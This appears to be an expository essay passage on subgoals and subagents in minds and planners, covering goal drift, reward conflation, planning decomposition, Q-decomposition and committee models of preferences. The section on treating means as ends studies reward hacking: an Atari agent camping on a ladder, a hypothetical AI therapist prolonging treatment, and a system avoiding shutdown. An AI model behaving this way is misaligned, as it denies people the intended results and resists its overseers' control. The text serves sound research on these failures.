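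Others objected that self-deception looks like subgoals scheming against each other, since people pursue status in ways they barely notice. The neuroscience commenter accepted the behavior but disputed the word "scheming". Someone who feels bad whenever readers push back on her comments may close the website before posting, which protects her from criticism as effectively as a plan would. She does this because closing the site has spared her bad feelings before, not because any part of her has worked out a series of steps.

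One opponent described lying awake with some "voters" in favor of sleep because tomorrow has to go well and others against it because sleep makes tomorrow come. These felt to the opponent like separate drives that communicate with each other. The contributor who had proposed the managed–unmanaged distinction took a middle position, arguing that one goal at a time controls working memory, but many subagents compete for control and much of the parallel processing happens outside awareness. Apart from the indirect neuroscience, both sides relied mainly on introspection, which is weak evidence about processes that neither side can observe directly.

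A more useful test would change what a background process's behavior achieves. One example in the discussion was a person trying to save money who felt tempted to buy a pizza quickly, before noticing the cost. If the website began showing the price in large print at the last step, hurrying would no longer help. A learned association would keep producing the urge to hurry, at least for a while, while a process that plans would try something else as soon as it knew about the change.

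How firmly a subgoal can hold on depends on whether the mind can plan for more than one goal at a time. If it can't, a subgoal that has lost control can't plan to get it back. The parent goal only has to regain the person's attention, and the main danger is that an absorbing subgoal holds that attention. If the mind can plan for several goals in parallel, the parent also has to deal with subgoals that keep working against it while the person is thinking about something else.

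### Subgoals that outlive their purpose

A subgoal can also survive because other goals have come to depend on it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo explained this in 2026 with an analogy to evolution. Some genes, such as those for chlorophyll in plants, hardly ever change because they evolved early and many later genes depend on them, so they are hard to replace without breaking the rest. If we sorted genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism reproduce, and terminal ones, which the organism exists to pass on, these genes would look terminal even though they aren't special in themselves. This classification would even yield some correct predictions, because other genes do evolve in ways that help to pass them on.

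Ngo thinks that human values grow in much the same way. People start with early values and develop strategies for achieving them. The strategies harden into goals and produce further strategies. One can then describe a person's goals by which have power over others and which are easiest to replace, without dividing them into terminal and instrumental ones. Suppose a baker first goes to a shop because it sells good cocoa. Over the years she makes friends with the owner, arranges her Saturdays around the trip, and rents a room nearby. When she gives up chocolate cake, she loses her original reason for the trip, but ending the trips would now upset everything she has built around them.

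One commenter preferred to compare goals to the staff of an organization. A few founders hire people to help them, those people hire others, and eventually there are six layers of middle management. Employees who stop being useful usually get fired, just as subgoals should be dropped. But some employees are hard to fire, and leaders can be pushed around by the culture of the people beneath them. The founders, who correspond to the original goals, may also retire or lose a power struggle. In the commenter's example, someone who has valued honesty since childhood gets a job that rewards lying, decides that honesty was only a means to an end, and starts to deceive people for the greater good.

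The same commenter wasn't convinced that this process is desirable. If the founders could press a button that kept their goals from drifting, with no downside, and later use everything the organization had gained for its original purpose, it seems they should press it. On this view, Ngo may be right about how minds work now, but a more rational mind would keep its subgoals subordinate.

Ngo questioned whether subgoals can be kept that weak when he replied to another commenter, who had argued that a new goal is always bad for the existing ones because it competes with them. Ngo said it is no worse for them than a new employee is for a company's existing employees. He assumes that a mind can't create a goal without making it terminal in some sense, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. The commenter accepted that this could be worth it when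 there was no other way to get the work done, but pointed out that in small cases planners often work out what to do directly from a goal, and asked why larger plans would be different. The programs that stack blocks or schedule oven time support this objection, since they can create and discard subgoals without acquiring new values.

Others objected that Ngo's account makes false predictions if it is taken as a full description of human values. Many people work for years at jobs they never grow to love, and many love something the first time they try it, with no earlier goal. Another commenter defended the old distinction between instrumental and terminal goals, arguing that instrumental goals depend on beliefs and so can rest on a mistake in a way that terminal goals can't.

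The point about beliefs suggests a test for whether a subgoal has outlived its purpose. One can tell the baker that the shop no longer sells cocoa and see how often she still goes on Saturdays. If she stops, the trip was still instrumental. If she goes as often as before, it has become independent of the cocoa, and if she goes once a month, it is somewhere in between. Ngo's description fits the in-between case more naturally than the older distinction does, but applying it still requires asking what each goal depends on, which is the question the older distinction was meant for.

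The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed that the parts of a person hold on to their goals for a different reason. He describes a person as a population of *interests*, like roommates who each want control of their shared room. Interests form through learning and compete according to how far in advance the person prefers their rewards. Because each interest may lose control later, it has an incentive to learn how to hold off its rivals.

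This can happen, for example, if the present worth of a reward is its size divided by 1 plus the delay in hours. At 6 p.m. the baker could eat her last bar of chocolate, for a reward of 4, or save it for a cake that will be ready at 10 p.m., for a reward of 10. At 8 a.m. the chocolate is worth 4/11, or about 0.36, and the cake is worth 10/15, or about 0.67, so she prefers the cake. At 6 p.m. the chocolate is worth 4 and the cake only 10/5, or 2, so she eats the chocolate. But in the morning, while her interest in the cake is stronger, she can leave the bar with a neighbor until it is time to bake.

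No parent process gave these interests their goals, and none of them can dismiss another. If they are agents, they are parts of the person, not helpers she created. In Ainslie's account, the interests learn their strategies, and this example doesn't require them to plan in parallel. The baker might hand over the chocolate because she thought it through, or because doing so has worked before.

### Rewarding the means

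In the cases so far, a subgoal escaped the control of a larger goal that was itself correct. It is worse to mistakenly include the subgoal in the larger goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight mistake of this kind can make a reinforcement learning system behave as badly as possible.

The model has three states, which can represent a kitchen robot's work. Most of the time, the robot waits for an order and earns nothing. In each waiting step, an order comes in with a small probability ε, and the robot gets cocoa and loses 1 point. It can then either serve the cake, earning M points, and go back to waiting, or stand still holding the cocoa, losing 1 point per step. If ε is 0.01 and M is 100, a robot that serves every order spends 100 of every 102 steps waiting, one holding cocoa and one serving cake. It averages (100 −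 1)/102, or about 0.97 points per step. A robot that stands still with the cocoa averages −1, the lowest possible score.

Holding cocoa is unpleasant in itself but leads to cake, so it has a low reward and a high *value*, meaning the total reward that the robot can expect from that state onward compared with its average. Marklund and colleagues say that a mistaken reward function r̂ conflates the two if it is a mixture of them:

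r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V

Here r is the true reward, V is the value, and β (0 < β ≤ 1) is the degree of conflation. Adding a constant to r̂ or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which behavior it favors. The table applies the formula to the kitchen with β = 0.03, measuring value from the waiting state.

| State | True reward | Value | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
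| Holding cocoa | −1 | 97.1 | 1.94 |
| Serving cake | 100 | 99.0 | 99.97 |

Serving cake is still worth about fifty times as much as holding cocoa, but the robot can hold cocoa in every step and serve cake only about once every 102 steps. Under the mistaken reward, it averages about 1 point per step by serving every order and 1.94 by standing still, so it stands still, and its true average falls to −1. With these numbers, this happens whenever β is above about 0.02. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the same thing happens once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

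Marklund and colleagues also show how a system could acquire such a reward function by learning from people's choices. In a common method, people choose between pairs of short sequences of events, and the system learns from their choices as if they were comparing only the rewards within each sequence. But people also think about what comes next. Someone who prefers a robot with cocoa to a robot without it may do so only because they expect cake. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose partly based on such expectations, and the sequences are single steps from the same starting state, then with enough data the method learns each state's value instead of its reward. This is complete conflation, with β equal to 1. In the kitchen with ε at 0.01, the robot would then stand still for any M above about 1.01.

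An environment is vulnerable when it has some states with a high reward that the system can't visit often, and others with a high value but a reward well below average that it can visit any number of times. Marklund and colleagues find this pattern in an earlier experiment in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. Completing the level ends the game, so the program can collect the final reward only once, but it can stay on the ladder indefinitely. The trained program went to the top rung and stayed there.

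Their other cases are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn that it is good when a patient resists washing their hands for one minute. A cured patient would stop coming, so the therapist could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. Marklund and colleagues caution that their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state model, and that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The Atari program is therefore evidence that the pattern occurs, but not of how often it occurs or how small a mistake is enough to cause it.

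People sometimes reward the means deliberately, because a system learns faster when it gets credit for progress. Researchers offer a similar explanation for why evolution gave animals desires for food and play, which are only indirectly related to passing on genes. Marklund and colleagues cite one way to get the benefit without the danger, a method by Andrew Ng and colleagues for adding rewards that speed up learning without changing which behavior is best.

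In the case of the robot with the cocoa, the whole system is doing what its reward function favors, and no subprocess is refusing an order from its parent. Sutton and colleagues' interruption rule wouldn't help, because the robot would compare standing still with serving the cake and find standing still better. Marklund and colleagues point out that the same mistake could make a system avoid being switched off. Suppose its designers want it to shut down, and it learns to treat each step toward shutting down as good in itself. Once it has shut down, it can't take any more of those steps, so it may stay on to keep taking them.

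## Describing one planner as several agents

A planner's behavior usually fits more than one description. When the baker goes out for cocoa, we can say that one woman is carrying out a plan, or that a cocoa subagent has taken charge of her for twenty minutes. Describing her as several agents is useful only if it predicts something the first description doesn't, or makes some calculation easier.

### Finding agents in a planning problem

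Describing one planner as several agents could make automated planning faster, and speed is easy to measure. *Automated Agent Decomposition for Classical Planning* (Crosby, Rovatsos and Petrick, 2013) describes a program that searches an ordinary planning problem, with no agents marked in it, for groups of variables that can serve as the internal states of separate agents.

The program starts from a causal graph of the problem. It draws an arrow from one variable to another if some action that changes the second has a precondition involving the first. In Crosby and colleagues' example, three robots in a small grid must each report, which they can do only from the same starred square. An arrow therefore runs from each robot's location to whether it has reported. Arrows run both ways between a robot's location and whether a square is free, because a robot can enter only a free square and frees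 a square by leaving it.

The program then looks for agents as follows:

1. Ignore every pair of arrows that run both ways. Each variable that still has an outgoing arrow but no incoming one becomes the start of a possible agent.
2. Add to each group any variable that is influenced only by variables already in the group.
3. Merge two groups if they overlap or if some action has preconditions in both.
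4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. If fewer than two groups remain, the problem has no split.

In the example, the program starts a separate group for each robot with the variable for its location, then adds the variable for whether that robot has reported. The variables for free squares don't belong to any robot, so the program treats them as part of a shared environment.

The program then plans for one robot at a time. At first, only one robot can reach the starred square, because it blocks the others. The program works out what the others need from that robot and gives it an extra subgoal of getting out of their way. A single central program makes the whole plan, so the robots do none of this themselves.

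The baker's four actions (going to the shop, heating the oven, mixing the batter and baking) are a good test of the method. Her money and the other ingredients never change, which leaves cocoa, oven, batter and cake as the four variables. Cocoa and the oven each start a group, and the batter joins the cocoa. But baking requires both batter and a hot oven, so the program merges the two groups and finds no separate agents in the plan, even though shopping and heating the oven look like separate errands.

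Crosby and colleagues ran the program on benchmark problems from the International Planning Competition, and it found splits in about a third of the domains. Most were the ones a person would choose, such as trucks in a delivery problem or satellites with their instruments. The program found no split in Sokoban, where one player pushes boxes around a warehouse, or in Visitall, where one robot has to visit a set of squares.

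The table compares search times with those of a similar planner that treats the problem as a whole. Each time is the total for the problems that every planner in the comparison solved.

| Domain | Seconds without a split | Seconds with a split | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | 316 | 0.54 | 585 |
| Airport | 66 | 0.6 | 110 |
| Transport | 3.57 | 0.09 | 40 |
| Rovers | 21 | 2.0 | 10.5 |
| Zenotravel | 2.7 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
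| Depot | 237 | 214 | 1.1 |
| Driverlog | 60 | 83 | 0.7 |

Splitting problems into agents made the planner much faster in a few domains and slightly slower in Driverlog. The median speed-up was 4.5 over all eleven sets of problems with a good split. Crosby and colleagues mention gains of "many orders of magnitude" in their conclusion, but the largest gain is a little under three orders of magnitude. Looking for agents is one of several good shortcuts. A third planner, LAMA, took 0.37 seconds on the elevator problems without splitting them into agents, and it solved 14 of them, compared with 12 for the planner that used the split.

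The groups also don't have to resemble agents in any other way. In a few problems from a woodworking domain, the program built its groups around paint colors, and in the card game Freecell it built them around suits. These splits didn't help the planner much, but they show that "agent" here means only a cluster of variables that other clusters don't affect. An earlier method by Nissim, Apsel and Brafman used a looser requirement and found splits in many more domains, so the number of agents in a problem also depends on the definition.

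### How planning cost depends on coupling

Splitting a planner into several agents saves the most work when the agents seldom have to coordinate. In *From One to Many* (2008), Brafman and Domshlak turned this intuition into a bound on the computation needed to plan for a team. They call an action *internal* if it involves only facts that no other agent affects or needs, and *public* otherwise. For a truck, driving is internal, but loading a parcel is public if another truck could also pick it up at the same place.

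Their method first guesses which public actions each agent will take and in what order. It then checks that the guesses fit together and asks each agent to fill in the internal actions between its public ones. If no guess works, the method allows every agent one more public action and tries again. In simplified form, the worst-case cost is

f(I) × exp(δ) + exp(δ × ω)

Here I is the computation needed to plan for the hardest single agent, and f adjusts it for having to plan around commitments. The value δ is the number of public actions the busiest agent needs in the plan that minimizes this number. The *tree-width* ω measures how tightly the agents are connected. It is 1 for a chain in which each agent affects only the next.

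The number of agents doesn't appear in either exponent. Suppose a kitchen has four cooks, each with five possible public actions, and nobody needs more than two of them. By Brafman and Domshlak's count, each cook then has 740 possible schedules of commitments. Doubling the number of cooks to eight gives each one 3,080 schedules, about four times as many. Doubling the coordination instead, so that each of the original four cooks needs up to four public actions, gives each one about 1.2 million schedules, more than 1,600 times the original 740.

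More detailed commitments can also make the agents less tightly connected. Suppose nine suppliers deliver to one baker. In the first version of the method, any of them might provide the flour, so the method has to check all their plans together, and ω grows with the number of suppliers. In the second version, the baker's commitment specifies who will deliver each thing and when. The method then has more possible commitments to consider, but it only has to check each supplier against the baker, and ω falls to 1. Prices save the restaurant's solvers work in a similar way.

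Brafman and Domshlak acknowledge that the bound helps little if one agent's own problem is about as hard as the whole problem. It is most useful when there are many small agents that interact only a little. *On the complexity of planning for agent teams*, a 2013 journal paper, applies the same idea to a single planner by recasting its problem as a team problem. This yields some of the strongest results then available on when single-agent planning is tractable.

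These are real gains from describing one planner as several agents. But in the mathematics, each agent is just a set of actions, much as a Cartesian frame represents an agent by its options. The bound does not depend on whether the agent adapts or has a goal it would pursue if the planner stopped giving it instructions.

Some problems require more than one body. *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* describes a burglary in which taking a diamond locks the door of the room, and the switch that opens it is in another room. A lone burglar would be trapped, but a second could use the switch to open the door. Most of the domains in a 2015 competition for multi-agent planners needed several agents only to make the plans more efficient. Even the burglary needs only one planner, since a single program could direct two robots.

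### Learning with one part for each reward

Reinforcement learning researchers also divide single learners into parts. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave each part its own reward function and learning process, and called the parts subagents. Each subagent supplies a Q-value for every action, based only on its own reward. A central arbiter adds up these values and takes the action with the highest sum.

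Scores contain more information than recommendations. Suppose a baker can turn left, turn right or go straight on. A cocoa subagent scores these 10, 0 and 8, and a butter subagent scores them 0, 10 and 8. If each recommends only its favorite, the arbiter has to choose between left and right. If it adds the scores, it gets 10, 10 and 16, and sends the baker straight on to a shop that sells both.

Adding the scores can lead to very poor choices, though, if each subagent assumes that it will control all the later choices. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a learner that can go left, go right or wait. Going left rewards the first subagent and ends the task. Going right rewards the second subagent and also ends the task. Suppose both rewards are 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward of 1 one step later is worth 0.9 now.

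The first subagent gives waiting a score of 0.9, because it expects to go left on the next step. The second also gives it 0.9, because it expects to go right. They can't both be correct, but the arbiter adds their scores anyway:

| Action | First subagent | Second subagent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The arbiter waits. The scores are the same on the next step, so it waits again and never collects either reward. This resembles the puzzle of the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water. The donkey could toss a coin because its options are equally good, but the learner has no tie to break, since waiting has the highest score.

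With equal rewards, this happens whenever γ is above 0.5. In general, γ has to exceed each reward's share of the total. If going left gave a reward of 4 and going right gave a reward of 1, the learner would wait forever only if γ were above 0.8.

The mistake comes from Q-learning, in which each subagent assumes that the next action will be the best one for itself. Russell and Zimdars found that the whole system reaches the best policy if the subagents instead use Sarsa, which learns from the action the learner actually takes next. Each subagent's scores then come to reflect the arbiter's policy.

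If the arbiter always waits, both subagents learn that waiting leads to nothing. Waiting then scores 0 in total and going left scores 1, so the arbiter stops waiting. Suppose it settles on left:

| Action | First subagent | Second subagent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

After the repair, waiting has the lowest sum, because the second subagent's prediction no longer assumes a move right afterwards. The repair works because both subagents predict the results of the same policy, so their scores add up to the whole learner's total expected reward, which is what the arbiter needs.

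Laroche and colleagues call this *empathic* planning and prove that it leads to the best overall policy when every subagent has access to the full situation. This guarantee does not hold when each subagent gets only part of the situation, but giving each subagent only a part is often the reason for dividing up the learner.

The methods were tested on a simplified version of Pac-Man, in which the player collects fruit in a maze and avoids two ghosts. This version has about 10²⁸ states, but a subagent for one piece of fruit has only 152, because it needs to track only which of 76 places the player is in and whether the fruit is still there. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, self-centered subagents, which each planned as if they controlled the player, sent the player to the middle of the maze, where it stood still until a ghost came close. Empathic subagents played almost perfectly after 10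 rounds of training. Self-centered subagents also did well with γ at 0.4, but they then gave little weight to distant fruit, and random noise in the rewards hurt them much more than it hurt the empathic subagents.

A description that is worse in principle can still be easier to learn. In another experiment, Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,000 examples from a small fruit-collecting task. A player that knew the values for the whole task perfectly would have done better than one that knew the self-centered subagents' values perfectly. But the networks learned the subagents' values more easily and played better with them, provided γ wasn't close to 1.

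In Q-decomposition, unlike the planning examples, the subagents are separate pieces of the program, and an engineer can change one subagent's reward without changing the others. But the repair makes them less like independent agents in one respect. While a self-centered cocoa subagent computes how it would get cocoa if it were in charge, a repaired one only predicts how much cocoa the arbiter's policy will bring. Kenton and colleagues' causal test might still count the repaired subagent as an agent, but one whose goal is to predict accurately, as it does with a critic.

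Researchers have also disagreed about what goals subagents should have. Sprague and Ballard warned that policies developed separately may work poorly when combined, and had each subagent learn in the context of the whole task. *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* (2006) contrasts subagents that share one goal with subagents whose goals may conflict, and argues that conflicting goals are more realistic. Conflict makes addition harder to justify, because someone must first put the subagents' rewards on a common scale, as with the restaurant's bread and cake.

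### A comparison of divided and undivided learners

In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg and colleagues compared a divided learner with an undivided one. They simulated each learner in a grid where different places held different amounts of several resources. The learner had to keep internal quantities, comparable to levels of food and water, close to their targets. The undivided learner used one overall measure of how well it was meeting all its needs, while the divided learner had a separate subagent for each need.

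The divided learner balanced its needs sooner, kept them balanced better after the environment changed, and coped better as the number of needs grew. Learners of this kind usually have to take some random actions to discover what is available, but the divided learner explored well without them. For example, a learner that needs food and water becomes relatively thirsty after eating, so the water subagent gains influence and draws it to another part of the grid. The learner therefore discovers new places while dealing with its most pressing need.

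Dulberg and colleagues attribute the advantage to this exploration and to each subagent having a simpler task to learn. They suggest that these advantages could also explain why people have so often described themselves as having multiple selves. That is a reasonable hypothesis about why such a mind would be useful, but simulations can't show that human minds are built this way. Some of the commenters who discussed managed agency thought that people mostly pursue one goal at a time.

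The result also doesn't mean that dividing a learner always helps. Both learners used deep Q-learning, a neural-network version of the method that made the other learner wait forever. An animal whose food and water run down can't wait for long without its scores changing, so the task may have been favorable. The experiment does show that the number of agents in a description can matter in practice. The two learners faced the same needs in the same world but behaved differently because one had separate learning processes.

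### Preferences as a committee

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argues for subagents starting from preferences, without discussing learning or search. Economists usually assume that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Wentworth considers what happens without this assumption, using pizza as an example.

Suppose someone will swap a plain cheese pizza for mushroom or pepperoni, but won't swap mushroom for pepperoni or pepperoni for mushroom. He isn't indifferent between the two, because he still refuses when the shop offers him a dollar to swap. We can't explain his choices by giving each pizza a single score. If mushroom and pepperoni had equal scores, he would swap for the dollar, and if one had a higher score, he would swap the other for it.

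A committee of two can explain it. One member ranks the pizzas mushroom, pepperoni, cheese, and the other ranks them pepperoni, mushroom, cheese. Both must approve every swap. They agree to give up cheese for either of the others, but one of them always vetoes a swap between mushroom and pepperoni. The description correctly predicts that what he eats for dinner will depend on which pizza he was given first. Like a market, such a committee can't lose by trading in a circle, because every member has to approve each step.

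The *order dimension* of a set of preferences is the smallest number of rankings that can represent it in this way. It is 1 for complete preferences and 2 for the pizza example. It can be higher if, for example, there are three toppings, each available on a basic or a deluxe pizza. The customer prefers every deluxe pizza to the basic pizzas with *other* toppings, but he can't decide between the basic and deluxe versions of the same topping, perhaps because the deluxe one has too much of it.

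Some committee member has to prefer the basic mushroom pizza to the deluxe one, or the committee would approve the upgrade. The same is true for pepperoni. One member can't hold both preferences, because that member would have to rank basic mushroom above deluxe mushroom, deluxe mushroom above basic pepperoni, basic pepperoni above deluxe pepperoni, and deluxe pepperoni above basic mushroom, which is circular. Each topping therefore needs its own member, so three toppings need at least three members.

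So the preferences determine how many members the committee has, but they may not determine each member's ranking. Suppose a customer refuses every swap among cheese, mushroom and pepperoni. A committee of two explains this if one member's ranking is the reverse of the other's. There are three such pairs of rankings, and they all predict the same behavior, so watching the customer can't tell us which pair, if any, he has.

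### Why the committee might merge

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argued that a capable committee wouldn't keep behaving like this. Its members could all do better by agreeing in advance, as with Alice and Bob's peppers and mushrooms.

Suppose the first member prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom, while the second prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. They agree that pepperoni is better than mushroom, but disagree about how anchovy compares with either. On half the evenings, the committee has a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy. On the other half, it has anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. The second member vetoes the swap to anchovy and the first vetoes the swap to pepperoni, so the committee eats mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time.

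If they promise beforehand to accept both swaps, they will eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. Both would gain from this promise, because the chance of anchovy stays the same and they get pepperoni instead of mushroom, as both wanted.

The two offers don't have to be equally common. If the first comes on 60 percent of evenings and the second on 20 percent, the members can agree to accept the first offer a third of the time and the second every time. This again moves 20 percent of evenings from mushroom to pepperoni without changing the chance of anchovy.

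In the case with equal chances, the committee now acts as if it had a single ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that the incentive to make such agreements pushes systems with incomplete preferences toward maximizing a single utility function. Someone who watched the committee after it signed would have no reason to describe it as two agents.

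As with the traders, the argument depends on the members keeping their promises. When the first offer comes, the member who dislikes anchovy would rather keep the mushroom pizza, and the benefit it was promised comes only on evenings with the second offer. The members also need some idea of how often each offer will arrive. A single person can often meet these conditions by adopting a rule and sticking to it, but a badly divided government may not be able to. The committee is therefore most informative about systems whose parts can veto a change but can't commit to a bargain.

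### Coalitions of goals

Ngo has defended a larger role for subagents. In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025), he argued for a theory that would apply at every scale, from the drives within a person to whole organizations. In what he calls *coalitional agency*, an agent is made up of smaller agents that both cooperate and compete. He proposed it as a research direction, and it isn't yet a complete theory.

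Part of Ngo's case concerns honesty. If a planner combines several goals by giving each a weight and maximizing the total, and the parts are agents that report their own preferences, each part has a reason to exaggerate. In the example with left and right, a subagent that reported 3 instead of 1 for its own direction would always get its way. A coalition therefore needs rules under which its members do best by telling the truth. The subagents in Q-decomposition don't have this problem, because they are trained to predict accurately and get no reward for influencing the arbiter. Ngo's concern applies to parts that can learn what their reports achieve, which are also the parts most reasonably called agents.

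In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) worked out when all members of one kind of coalition would benefit from joining it. They represent each member by a probability distribution over the outcomes that could result if it acted alone. The member's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so it strongly dislikes outcomes it would rarely bring about.

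The coalition combines the distributions by *logarithmic pooling*. For each outcome, it raises every member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. With two members of equal weight, this means taking the square root of the product of their probabilities before rescaling. A coalition is unanimously beneficial if every member has a higher expected utility under the pooled distribution than it would by acting alone.

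The members of a coalition can't all benefit if there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose one member would choose cake 80 percent of the time and the other would choose it 60 percent of the time. The first would benefit only if the probability of cake rose above 80 percent, but the pooled probability always falls between 60 and 80 percent. Lee and colleagues also proved that the members can't all benefit if the coalition averages their distributions, however many outcomes there are.

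With three or more outcomes and logarithmic pooling, it is possible. Here is an invented example with two equal members who mostly want the same dessert:

| Dessert | First member alone | Second member alone | Logarithmic pool | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate cake | 90% | 90% | 91.8% | 90% |
| Lemon tart | 8% | 2% | 4.1% | 5% |
| Plum tart | 2% | 8% | 4.1% | 5% |

Each member's expected utility rises from −0.375 when acting alone to −0.360 under the logarithmic pool, but falls to −0.417 under the simple average. The logarithmic pool makes the disputed tarts less likely overall and the shared favorite more likely. In this example, that is enough to make up for the first member getting less lemon tart and more plum tart.

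The members are again hard to identify from outside. If we split one member into two identical copies and divide its weight between them, the pooled distribution stays the same. A different pair who disagree somewhat less about the tarts could produce the same distribution, and both would still benefit. We can use the theory to check whether a proposed set of members would have a reason to cooperate, but to find out whether a system contains those members, we would have to look inside it or intervene on its parts.

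Lee and colleagues apply their framework to language models and describe how encouraging a benevolent persona could also strengthen an opposing one. Their analysis suggests that bringing out the opposing persona and then suppressing it would reduce misalignment more than reinforcing the benevolent persona alone. This follows from their mathematical model, and it would take experiments to show how well real language models fit it.

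### Terminal goals and errands

The members of these committees and coalitions have terminal goals. If the baker decides to make a lemon cake instead of a chocolate one, a committee member who loves chocolate will keep objecting, whereas the subgoal of getting cocoa, if it works properly, will end.

Because the baker cares only about her cake, her preferences over outcomes form a single ranking, which has an order dimension of 1. She is therefore a committee of one, however many subgoals her plan has. We can use arguments about committees to count the terminal goals a planner is trying to reconcile, but not to decide whether the part of her that is out buying cocoa is an agent.
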